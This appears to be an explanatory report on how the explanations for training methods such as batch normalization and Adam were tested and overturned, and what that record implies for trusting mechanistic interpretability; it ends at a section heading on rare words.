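# What overturned explanations of training methods teach about trusting mechanistic interpretability

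## What counts as a mechanistic explanation, and when has one been overturned?

Much of the progress in deep learning has come from training methods, informally called training tricks, which make a neural network train faster or more stably, or perform better once trained. The inventors of a training method usually publish it with an explanation of why it works. Some of those explanations failed when other researchers tested them, although the methods stayed in use. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and what they compute, and its explanations take much the same form. The record of the older explanations is therefore some guide to how far we should trust the newer ones.

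### How a network is trained

A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. In a language model, the input represents text, and the last layer gives a score to every possible next word. The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless.

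Training adjusts the weights. A loss function expresses in a single number how far the outputs lie from the right ones. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

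The learning rate sets the size of the step. At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 whose gradient entry is 3 moves to 1.7. Steps overshoot if the rate is too high, and training is slow if it is too low. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at each step would take too much computation, so each step uses a batch, a small random sample of the examples. The sampling adds some noise to every step.

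A training method alters some part of this loop, such as the size of the steps, the starting weights or the numbers that pass between layers. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty to how the ingredients of training interact. They also concede that practitioners found most current training methods by trial and error. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that large experiments and benchmark scores drive progress more than explanatory theory does. A method can therefore be standard practice for years before anyone knows why it works.

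### Three claims about one method

Suppose a gardener digs coffee grounds into a rose bed and the roses flower better. The gardener explains that coffee makes the soil more acid and that roses do well in acid soil. This explanation makes three claims: the grounds help the roses, they make the soil more acid, and they help because they make the soil more acid. Comparing the bed with an untreated one would test the first claim, and a soil meter would test the second. Even if both tests support the gardener, the third claim could still be wrong, since the grounds might help by holding water and the acidity might be a side effect. To test the third claim, the gardener has to change the acidity itself, for example by adding enough lime to cancel the increase and checking whether the roses still do better.

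Accounts of training methods have the same structure: a method helps, it changes some internal quantity, and it helps because it changes that quantity. Only the last claim is a mechanistic explanation, meaning a claim that a result comes about through a named internal quantity or process. That quantity is the mediator, like acidity in the rose bed.

Papers often fail to separate these claims. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize speculation that is presented as explanation and that later authors repeat as fact. One of their examples is the original account of batch normalization, a method that rescales activations during training. They contrast it with the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. That paper speculates at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section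 marked as motivation. Even the claim that a method helps can be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published gains first credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings.

People can use a method without knowing why it works. The machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi defended doing so in a 2017 talk, quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, where he said he was fine with taking an aeroplane though he has only a vague idea of how one works. For this report, it matters more that a method's success is poor evidence for any particular explanation of it, because every rival explanation predicts the same success.

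### The tools of mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually reverse-engineer a network after it has been trained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a demanding definition, under which an explanation must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a causal chain without gaps, and be open to refutation.

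Researchers usually study a circuit, a set of connected network components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, these components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks that process each position separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full network's performance on a task. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish matching the network's outputs from matching its intermediate steps, which is a stricter requirement. A circuit can produce the same answers as the network through different steps, just as two pupils can work out 12 times 15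 by different methods and both get 180.

Ablation is the simplest causal test. The researcher removes or neutralises a component, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and observes how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher stores the activations from a clean run on the Eiffel Tower prompt, then does a corrupted run on the Colosseum prompt. The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but gives one component its stored value from the clean run. If the patched run outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

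The size of the effect comes from the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to candidate words before it converts them into probabilities. With made-up values, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The patching score is the distance that the patch covered, divided by the whole distance between the corrupted and the clean run:

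(3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside that range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes of its own version of the measure. A patched difference of −3.8 would give a score of −0.1, which indicates that the component pushes against the right answer.

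The figure depends on the experimenter's choice of metric, method of corrupting the prompt, and direction of patching. If Paris and Rome were the only candidates, the logits above would give "Paris" a probability of 4.7% in the corrupted run, 95.3% in the patched run and 99.3% in the clean run. Applying the same formula to those probabilities gives 0.96 instead of 0.75, which makes the component look almost sufficient by itself. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also favors continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work. Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting the prompt when they studied factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, swapping the subject for another and adding random noise to the subject's internal representation. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer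 16, which hardly showed when they swapped the subject. Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary.

A probe involves no intervention. It is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation. It can succeed on activations that don't affect the output, so they would use probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

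Sparse autoencoders address a different problem: single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item matches one concept. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

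The three claims from the rose bed also apply here. The first is that a network shows some behaviour, the second is that an internal part carries information relevant to that behaviour, and the third is that the network uses that part to produce the behaviour. A successful probe supports the second claim but leaves the third open. Ablation and patching provide evidence about the third, but only for the prompts and measures the experimenter chose.

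### Four verdicts on an explanation

Explanations are rarely refuted or confirmed outright, so it helps to have four verdicts. Each applies only to the mechanistic explanation, not to whether the method works.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the gardener might find |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | The evidence contradicts the explanation | With lime holding the acidity steady, the roses gain just as much |
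| Weakened | The evidence leaves the mediator a minor role | The lime removes a tenth of the gain |
| Narrowed | The evidence confines the explanation to some settings | The lime removes the gain on chalk but not on clay |
| Standing | The evidence has so far supported the explanation | The lime removes the gain wherever anyone has tried it |

An explanation counts as overturned only if it fails a test that could have detected the mediator's effect. The mediator may not change when the method is used, or may change in the wrong direction, or the benefit may persist when an experimenter holds the mediator fixed. Such results need careful interpretation inside trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe backup behaviour, in which other components compensate for a missing one, so an unchanged output after an ablation does not prove that the component had no effect before.

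An explanation counts as weakened only if someone has measured how much of the effect passes through its proposed mediator. Showing that a rival explanation works isn't enough, because both mechanisms can contribute, just as acidity and moisture can both help roses.

Showing that an explanation should be narrowed requires running the same test in several settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so every explanation has a scope, even if it is unstated. An explanation is narrowed when its scope turns out to be smaller than claimed, though it may be entirely correct within that scope. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make a related complaint that researchers fit ad hoc hypotheses to curiosities. One of their cases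 is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but only much later starts to do well on new ones. Grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and a true account of it might explain little about large models.

An explanation stands only if it has survived at least one test that it could have failed, and it could still be overturned later. An untested explanation is still a hypothesis, however plausible. Sharkey and colleagues consider it regrettably common in mechanistic interpretability to confuse hypotheses with conclusions.

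*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. It would therefore have been wrong to declare either explanation overturned on the basis of the other.

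### Why compare the two fields

The theory of training and mechanistic interpretability both try to explain neural networks. Simon and colleagues compare the first to physics and the second to biology, since they study networks at different levels of abstraction. Researchers in either field can record a value inside a network, change it and run the network again, so the tests that showed an explanation of training was wrong have close counterparts for circuits.

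Explanations in both fields also tend to begin with an intuitive picture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accept intuition as a starting point but argue that unverified intuition has already misled interpretability researchers. They illustrate the danger with the bell curve. In one dimension, most values drawn from it lie near the centre, but in very many dimensions most lie in a thin shell at a nearly constant distance from the centre, leaving the middle almost empty. Networks operate on lists of thousands of numbers, so pictures drawn from two or three dimensions can mislead researchers studying either training or circuits.

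An explanation of a training method usually covers many networks and many runs, whereas a circuit claim often concerns one behaviour of one finished network, so a failure rate from one field does not transfer directly to the other. A training method also still works after its explanation is overturned, so its users lose little, but an overturned circuit claim usually leaves nothing comparable to use, because the explanation was all it provided. Monitoring is a partial exception. Sharkey and colleagues think that even shallow, correlational readings of a network's internals could help to flag dangerous behaviour. Such a monitor could stay useful after the explanation of its mechanism had failed, provided that someone had tested its warnings separately.

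## Why does batch normalization help, and why did two explanations fail?

Batch normalization still speeds up training, though two explanations of why it does have been undermined. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and argued that it works by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Three years later, a group at MIT found strong evidence against that explanation and proposed that the method helps by making the loss smoother. In 2021, other researchers showed that the measurements behind the smoothness explanation did not support it.

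### The method

Batch normalization works on one unit at a time, across all the examples in a batch. It subtracts the unit's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns along with its weights:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here x is the unit's value for one example, before the nonlinear function, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that unit's values over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

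Suppose four examples give the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. Setting γ = 5 and β = 10 would restore the original values, so the layer can still compute anything it could without normalization.

If a training step doubles the weights that feed this unit, its values become 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean is now 20 and the standard deviation 10, so the normalized values are the same as before. Only γ and β can change the mean and spread of what the unit passes on. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics, so that its output for one input does not depend on the others in the batch.

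### Internal covariate shift

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system learned from and the inputs it meets later. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to the layers inside a network and called it internal covariate shift. Each layer gets its inputs from the layers below, whose weights change at every step, so the distribution of those inputs keeps changing and the layer has to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy were especially concerned about the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens for large positive and negative inputs. If a unit's inputs drift into the flat parts, its gradient nearly vanishes and learning slows. Batch normalization should prevent this drift by fixing the mean and variance of the inputs. In this explanation, the mediator is the stability of each layer's inputs.

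They had strong evidence that the method helps. They added it to Inception, an image classifier, and trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Network | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With normalization | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With normalization, rate × 5 | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
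| With normalization, rate × 30 | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The runs at higher learning rates also changed other settings, such as removing dropout. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the top two rows, where normalization cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3 at the same learning rate. Without normalization, raising the learning rate fivefold made the weights grow too large for the computer to represent.

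Ioffe and Szegedy had much weaker evidence that batch normalization stabilizes layer inputs. They trained a small network of sigmoid units on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer, which moved much less with normalization. No experiment varied the stability of the inputs separately from normalization, so they didn't test whether stability was the reason the method helped. They also reported that a normalized Inception with sigmoid units reached 69.8% accuracy, while the unnormalized version never did better than chance, and they credited the reduction in covariate shift. But this result shows only that the method works in a hard case, not that reduced covariate shift is the reason.

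### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) ran the missing test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They mainly trained VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training ran for 15,000 steps with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Normalization made training much faster and raised accuracy on new images from 80% to 83%. Yet the distributions of layer inputs looked almost as stable over time without normalization as with it.

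They then created covariate shift on purpose. After each normalization layer, they multiplied every unit's values by a random factor between 1 and 1.25 and added a random offset between −0.5 and 0.5. They drew a new factor and offset for every unit at each training step, with a little extra variation between examples. Ignoring that extra variation, normalized values of −1.4 and 1.4 might become −1.28 and 2.08 at one step (factor 1.2, offset 0.4) and −1.84 and 1.24 at the next (factor 1.1, offset −0.3).

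If stable inputs produced the benefit, this noise should have destroyed it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the unnormalized one, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all, so it was strong enough to do damage. The next normalization layer may well repair some of the harm by subtracting part of each added offset, but the 2015 explanation was about the inputs each layer receives, and those still changed at every step.

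Mean and variance may be the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to the original intuition that a layer must adjust to changes in earlier layers. They computed the gradient G for one layer's weights, updated all the layers before it, and then computed the new gradient G′ for the same weights and batch. The shift is the length of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. For example, if G is (3, 4) and G′ is (4, 3), the shift is √2, or about 1.4. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction.

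They measured this in VGG and in a 25-layer linear network. They trained the linear network on its whole dataset at every step, so neither nonlinearity nor the sampling noise of batches could explain any difference. In VGG, the shift was similar or larger with normalization. The linear network had almost no shift throughout training without normalization. With normalization, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network performed far better.

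They also tried normalizations that subtract the mean but divide by another measure of the activations' size, such as one based on absolute values or the largest value. These do not hold the variance fixed, and the layer inputs shifted more than in an unnormalized network. Training still went about as well as with batch normalization, and in the linear network the version based on absolute values did better.

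Batch normalization hardly changed covariate shift or increased it, and it still helped when the experimenters destabilized the inputs. These results overturn the covariate shift explanation for the networks they tested. They left out residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, because the shortcuts seem to bring similar benefits and would have confused the comparison. Their preliminary runs on other designs gave similar results.

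### A smoother loss landscape

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss landscape smoother, so that gradients are more reliable and larger steps are safe. This landscape has one dimension for every weight, and its height is the loss. The gradient gives the slope only at the current point, but a training step relies on that slope over its whole length. In a smooth landscape the slope changes slowly, so the step changes the loss by roughly the amount the gradient predicts.

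Their main measure was effective smoothness. From the current weights θ, they moved against the gradient of the loss f, up to a maximum distance set by α. They recorded the largest change in the gradient relative to the distance covered:

effective smoothness = maximum over 0 < s ≤ α of ‖∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ − s∇f(θ))‖ / ‖s∇f(θ)‖

Despite the name, a lower value means a smoother landscape, because the measure divides the change in the gradient by the distance moved. If the gradient falls from 10 to 8 over a distance of 0.1, the ratio is 20. The reported values were lower with normalization in both VGG and the linear network. In a related measurement on VGG, the gradient changed close to 100 times less along the path with normalization. The alternative normalizations also smoothed the landscape, which fitted the idea that the successful methods shared this effect.

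They also had a theorem. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, ĝ the same gradient after inserting a normalization layer, and ŷ the normalized outputs. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (Σg)²/m − (Σgŷ)²/m)

The two subtracted terms correspond to the parts of the gradient that would move all the examples' outputs up or down together, or only stretch them apart. Normalization cancels both changes, so those parts disappear. The factor γ²/σ² shrinks the gradient further if σ is larger than γ, but enlarges it if σ is smaller.

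The theorem covers one layer and treats γ and β as constants. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, objected that it does not extend to the whole network because it ignores interactions between layers. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, argued that such smoothing could at best speed up convergence by a constant factor.

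One of the 2018 paper's supporting results, a lemma that normalization starts training closer to an optimum, was wrong. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) refuted it with a single neuron, two weights and three examples. Without normalization, the best weights are (1, 3), and the counterexample starts the neuron there. The lemma then implies that the normalized neuron also has an optimum at that point, but its gradient there is (−0.34, 0.11) instead of zero. This disproves the lemma as a general statement. The 2025 paper's title is broader than this result, since normalization might still improve the starting point in many real networks.

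### The stability limit

The more damaging objection depends on a fact about gradient descent that is easiest to derive on the simplest curved function, f(x) = ½ax². The number a is the curvature, and the gradient is ax. With learning rate η, which this literature also calls the step size, one step gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Every step multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − ηa. The process settles at the minimum, x = 0, only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. Beyond that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. At a step size of 0.1 the limit is 2/0.1 = 20:

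| Curvature a | Factor | x after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 |

With a curvature of 21, x is about 117 times its starting value after 50 steps.

The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On a quadratic function, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if even one direction has curvature above 2/η.

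In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness of real networks trained on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. Training on a quadratic function would have diverged, but the networks' loss kept falling, though unevenly. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they trained a normalized VGG with steps so small that stability never became a constraint, the sharpness climbed from 6.4 to about 2,228. They did not know why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed the rise without defining its mechanism.

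### Measuring beyond the step

If the step size determines where the sharpness settles, normalization can do little to make the path smoother. Cohen and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained two small image classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, one with batch normalization and one without, at the same set of step sizes η. They measured effective smoothness over a single training step. In both networks it stayed near zero at first, then jumped to 2/η and remained there. The normalized network still trained faster at every step size, so a difference in smoothness along the path could not have been the reason.

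They then reread the 2018 plots. The VGG runs used a step size of 0.1, for which the limit is 20. Effective smoothness hovered around 20 with and without normalization, and the normalized network's curve was steadier but no lower.

The VGG runs used small batches, whereas Cohen and colleagues' main results concern full-batch training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that with small batches, the sharpness of the full loss settles below 2/η, at a level that depends on the batch size. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient does settle at 2/η in small-batch training. Effective smoothness also measures curvature along a gradient, so a value of 20 is plausible for a small-batch run, although the two measures are not identical.

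The 25-layer linear network had seemed to offer better evidence, because its effective smoothness was far worse without normalization. But Santurkar and colleagues had measured it over distances of up to 30 times the step size. Their measure takes the worst value anywhere in that range, so ground that the training step never reaches can determine the result. Suppose the gradient changes by 20 per unit of distance over the length of one step, and by 200 per unit beyond that. Measured over one step, effective smoothness is 20. Measured over 30 steps' length, it is

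(1 × 20 + 29 × 200) / 30 = 194

The actual training step is the same in both cases. Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds and the original step size of one millionth, which puts the limit at 2 million. They reproduced the large gap at 30 times the step size, but both networks hovered at the limit at the step size itself.

So smoothness does not explain faster training at a given learning rate, at least in these full-batch runs. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) had already given another reason to doubt the smoothness explanation. It describes two networks that differ only in how they compute the normalization statistics. Their largest eigenvalues are almost equal, but one trains much faster.

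However, Santurkar and colleagues chose the long range to reflect the learning rates usable in training, and the appendix concedes that the gap at 30 times the step size may explain why normalized networks permit larger steps. If the loss surface stays smooth well past the current step, raising the learning rate is less risky.

Evidence for this more modest version is mixed. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the learning rate causes much of the flattening. In their small unnormalized network, sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, not far above the limits of 20 and 200. They concluded that the smoothing usually credited to batch normalization appears only with a large learning rate. A normalized network trained at the very low rate of 0.001 peaked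 at 12.05 on their measure of gradient noise, compared with 3.30 for an unnormalized one at 0.01. This shows that normalization alone does not guarantee a smooth path, but because the learning rates differ, the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization.

The effect also varies with the design of the network. Yao and colleagues removed batch normalization from residual networks and found that the landscape became sharper in versions with 32 and 38 layers but flatter in one with 20. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021), Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues saw the expected pattern in a wide residual network, which started out sharper without normalization and then diverged at learning rates above 0.1. In DenseNet, another image classifier, the normalized version started out sharper, and some of its runs diverged at lower rates than the unnormalized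 version's did. Yet when they raised the rate gradually from zero, only the normalized version could train above 0.1, even though it had started out sharper. The smoothness explanation for why normalized networks tolerate large steps therefore applies only to some networks.

### Tolerance of large learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) concluded that most of the benefit of batch normalization comes from the higher learning rate it allows. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With normalization, it could use a learning rate of 0.1 and finished in 165 passes through the data. Without normalization, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and ended at a lower accuracy. When they also trained the normalized network at 0.0001, it did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its results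 fell between those at 0.0001 and 0.1.

They also found that when an update at a high learning rate made an unnormalized network diverge, the activations grew from layer to layer, until those in late layers were orders of magnitude larger than those in early ones. Batch normalization resets their scale at every layer, so the growth cannot build up. Two further experiments support this account. When the batch statistics were updated only at every other step, the network could no longer train at high rates. A single normalization layer at the very end of the network allowed rates of up to 0.03 and provided about two-thirds of the total gain in accuracy.

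Tolerance of large learning rates cannot be the whole explanation, because normalization also speeds up training when the rate is unchanged. At a step size of 0.16, Cohen and colleagues needed 329 steps to train a VGG with normalization and 1,782 without it. Ioffe and Szegedy found a 2.3-fold speedup at their original learning rate. Both experiments measured training speed at ordinary rates, in different networks, whereas Bjorck and colleagues compared final accuracy in a 110-layer network at a tiny rate. There is good causal evidence for the explanation in that network, but elsewhere tolerance of large rates can account for only part of the benefit.

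### Length and direction

Another account starts from the example in which doubling the weights left the normalized values unchanged. If the length of a unit's weight vector w has no effect on its output, only the direction of w matters, and the learned scale γ takes over the role of length. Kohler and colleagues write the weights that the unit effectively uses as

effective weights = γ × w / ‖w‖

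where ‖w‖ is a length that takes the spread of the inputs into account. Gradient descent can then search for the right direction and the right length separately.

They proved that this separation can help in one simple problem, finding a plane that divides two classes of points, when the data follow a bell curve. Ordinary gradient descent converges slowly on this problem. With the separation and suitably adapted step sizes, it converges exponentially, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step. For example, an error that shrinks by 10% per step falls to a ten-thousandth of its original size in 88 steps, while an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, needs 10,000. They extended the result to the units of a multilayer network under similar assumptions about the data.

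Real data may not satisfy those assumptions, but experiments on real datasets agreed with the analysis. Weight normalization provides indirect support, because it also separates length from direction and speeds up training in a similar way, but without using batch statistics. Nobody in this line of work has measured how much of batch normalization's benefit in an ordinary network comes from the separation, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for such networks.

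The same property complicates comparisons at matched learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that if the weights before a normalization layer double, their gradient halves. Because the step is half as long and the weight vector twice as long, the vector's direction turns only about a quarter as much. Two networks with the same nominal learning rate may therefore take steps of very different effective size, and that size changes during training as the weights grow or shrink. Sharpness also depends on the length of the weights. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) avoids this problem by measuring sharpness with the weights rescaled to unit length. It proves that this form of sharpness falls when gradient descent trains a normalized network with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

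### Where the question stands

Santurkar and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the 2021 appendix. The closest follow-up is by Gilmer and colleagues, who considered their results broadly consistent with the smoothness view but reported the exceptions in DenseNet. No single account yet explains both the fivefold gain in VGG at a matched step size and the lack of any gain in the 110-layer network at a very low step size.

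Recent work has added possible mechanisms without settling the question. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) describes theoretical explanations as still limited and argues that normalization restricts a network's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can fit. That would affect performance on new data more than training speed. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) identifies an unintended side effect. Activation functions whose outputs tend to be positive steadily push the weights towards negative values, and subtracting the mean suppresses this drift. Many newer networks use normalization that rescales without subtracting the mean, so they probably lack this protection. Theorists also continue to study batch normalization in simplified settings, as in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026).

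Teaching material has lagged behind the research. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) likewise describes later layers as chasing a moving target. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports the 2018 argument that smoothing explains the benefit better, and recommends the smoothness view as more directly testable, though Cohen and colleagues had already tested it five years earlier.

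## What happened to the explanations of Adam, warmup and weight decay?

Unlike batch normalization, which changes the network itself, Adam, warmup and weight decay change how training updates the weights. All three are standard in training language models, and later work has revised the early explanations of each. Adam has the longest history of revised explanations. Since 2019 researchers have attributed its advantage over plain gradient descent to noise, to rare words and to the structure of transformers, but a large comparison in June 2026 found that none of these alone explains it across datasets and network designs.

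### The update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training step described earlier. With weights θ, learning rate η and the current batch's gradient g, it is

θ ← θ − ηg

Most practitioners add momentum, which replaces g with a running total of recent gradients, so that steady directions build up and back-and-forth ones cancel. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

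m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

β₁ is typically set to 0.9 and β₂ to between 0.95 and 0.999. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam rescales them in the early steps to remove the resulting bias.

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 2 and 0.002. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.0002. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves both by 0.001, because m/√v equals 1 for each. If the first gradient alternates between 2 and −2, the gradients almost cancel in m while √v stays at 2, and Adam's steps shrink to about a twentieth of the learning rate. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, and Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount.

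Adam doesn't always outperform SGD. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and got 69.9% accuracy with SGD but 66.5% with Adam. On transformers, Adam usually beats SGD by a wide margin. Any explanation of Adam's advantage therefore has to explain why it is absent on many image tasks.

### Heavy-tailed noise

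Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, proposed that the difference comes from the noise in sampling batches. They measured how far each batch's gradient was from the gradient over all the data in an untrained BERT (a transformer language model) and an untrained ResNet50 (an image classifier). For ResNet50, the distances clustered around their average. For BERT, some were far larger than the rest, and the estimated variance had not settled after nearly ten million samples. A distribution with so many extreme values is called heavy-tailed, and its variance may be infinite.

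SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a single extreme batch can throw it off course. Even on the simple function f(x) = x²/2, noise of infinite variance provably keeps the expected squared gradient infinite at any fixed learning rate. Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold, restores convergence. Adam also limits the damage, because it divides m by √v and an extreme gradient raises both. In this explanation, the mediator is resistance to extreme gradients.

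The link between heavy tails and Adam's advantage rested on measurements of only two networks, which also differed in data and design. Clipping sped up SGD on BERT, but SGD still did worse than Adam, which fitted the noise explanation less well. A new method that clipped each weight's momentum separately beat Adam on BERT, but it also gave each weight its own step size, so its success did not show that noise was responsible. The paper claimed only that heavy-tailed noise was one cause.

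### Training without noise

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether Adam outperforms SGD because it handles sampling noise better. They removed this noise by using the whole dataset at every step, which should eliminate any advantage that came from resisting it. They compared the two methods on two image tasks and three language tasks, tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, and repeated each run with three random seeds. In full-batch training, the gap in training loss stayed about the same or grew, especially on the language tasks.

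A full-batch run takes far fewer steps, which could have hurt SGD more than Adam. They therefore also compared the two optimizers at intermediate batch sizes after a similar number of steps, and the gap grew with the batch size. SGD made nearly the same progress per step at most batch sizes, so it gained little from less noisy gradients. Adam made more progress per step as the noise fell.

Sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam in full-batch training, although with small batches it was sometimes worse than SGD. This suggests that Adam's advantage in full-batch training comes mainly from giving all weights steps of similar size, but it doesn't explain why that helps more on text than on images.

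On these tasks, the test ruled out heavy-tailed noise as the explanation for the gap between Adam and SGD, because Adam kept its advantage when the noise was removed. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues left open whether heavy tails matter when training with small batches. They also kept momentum at 0.9 and the learning rate constant within each run, and later work showed that SGD on transformers is sensitive to settings like these.

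### Rare words and unlike parts

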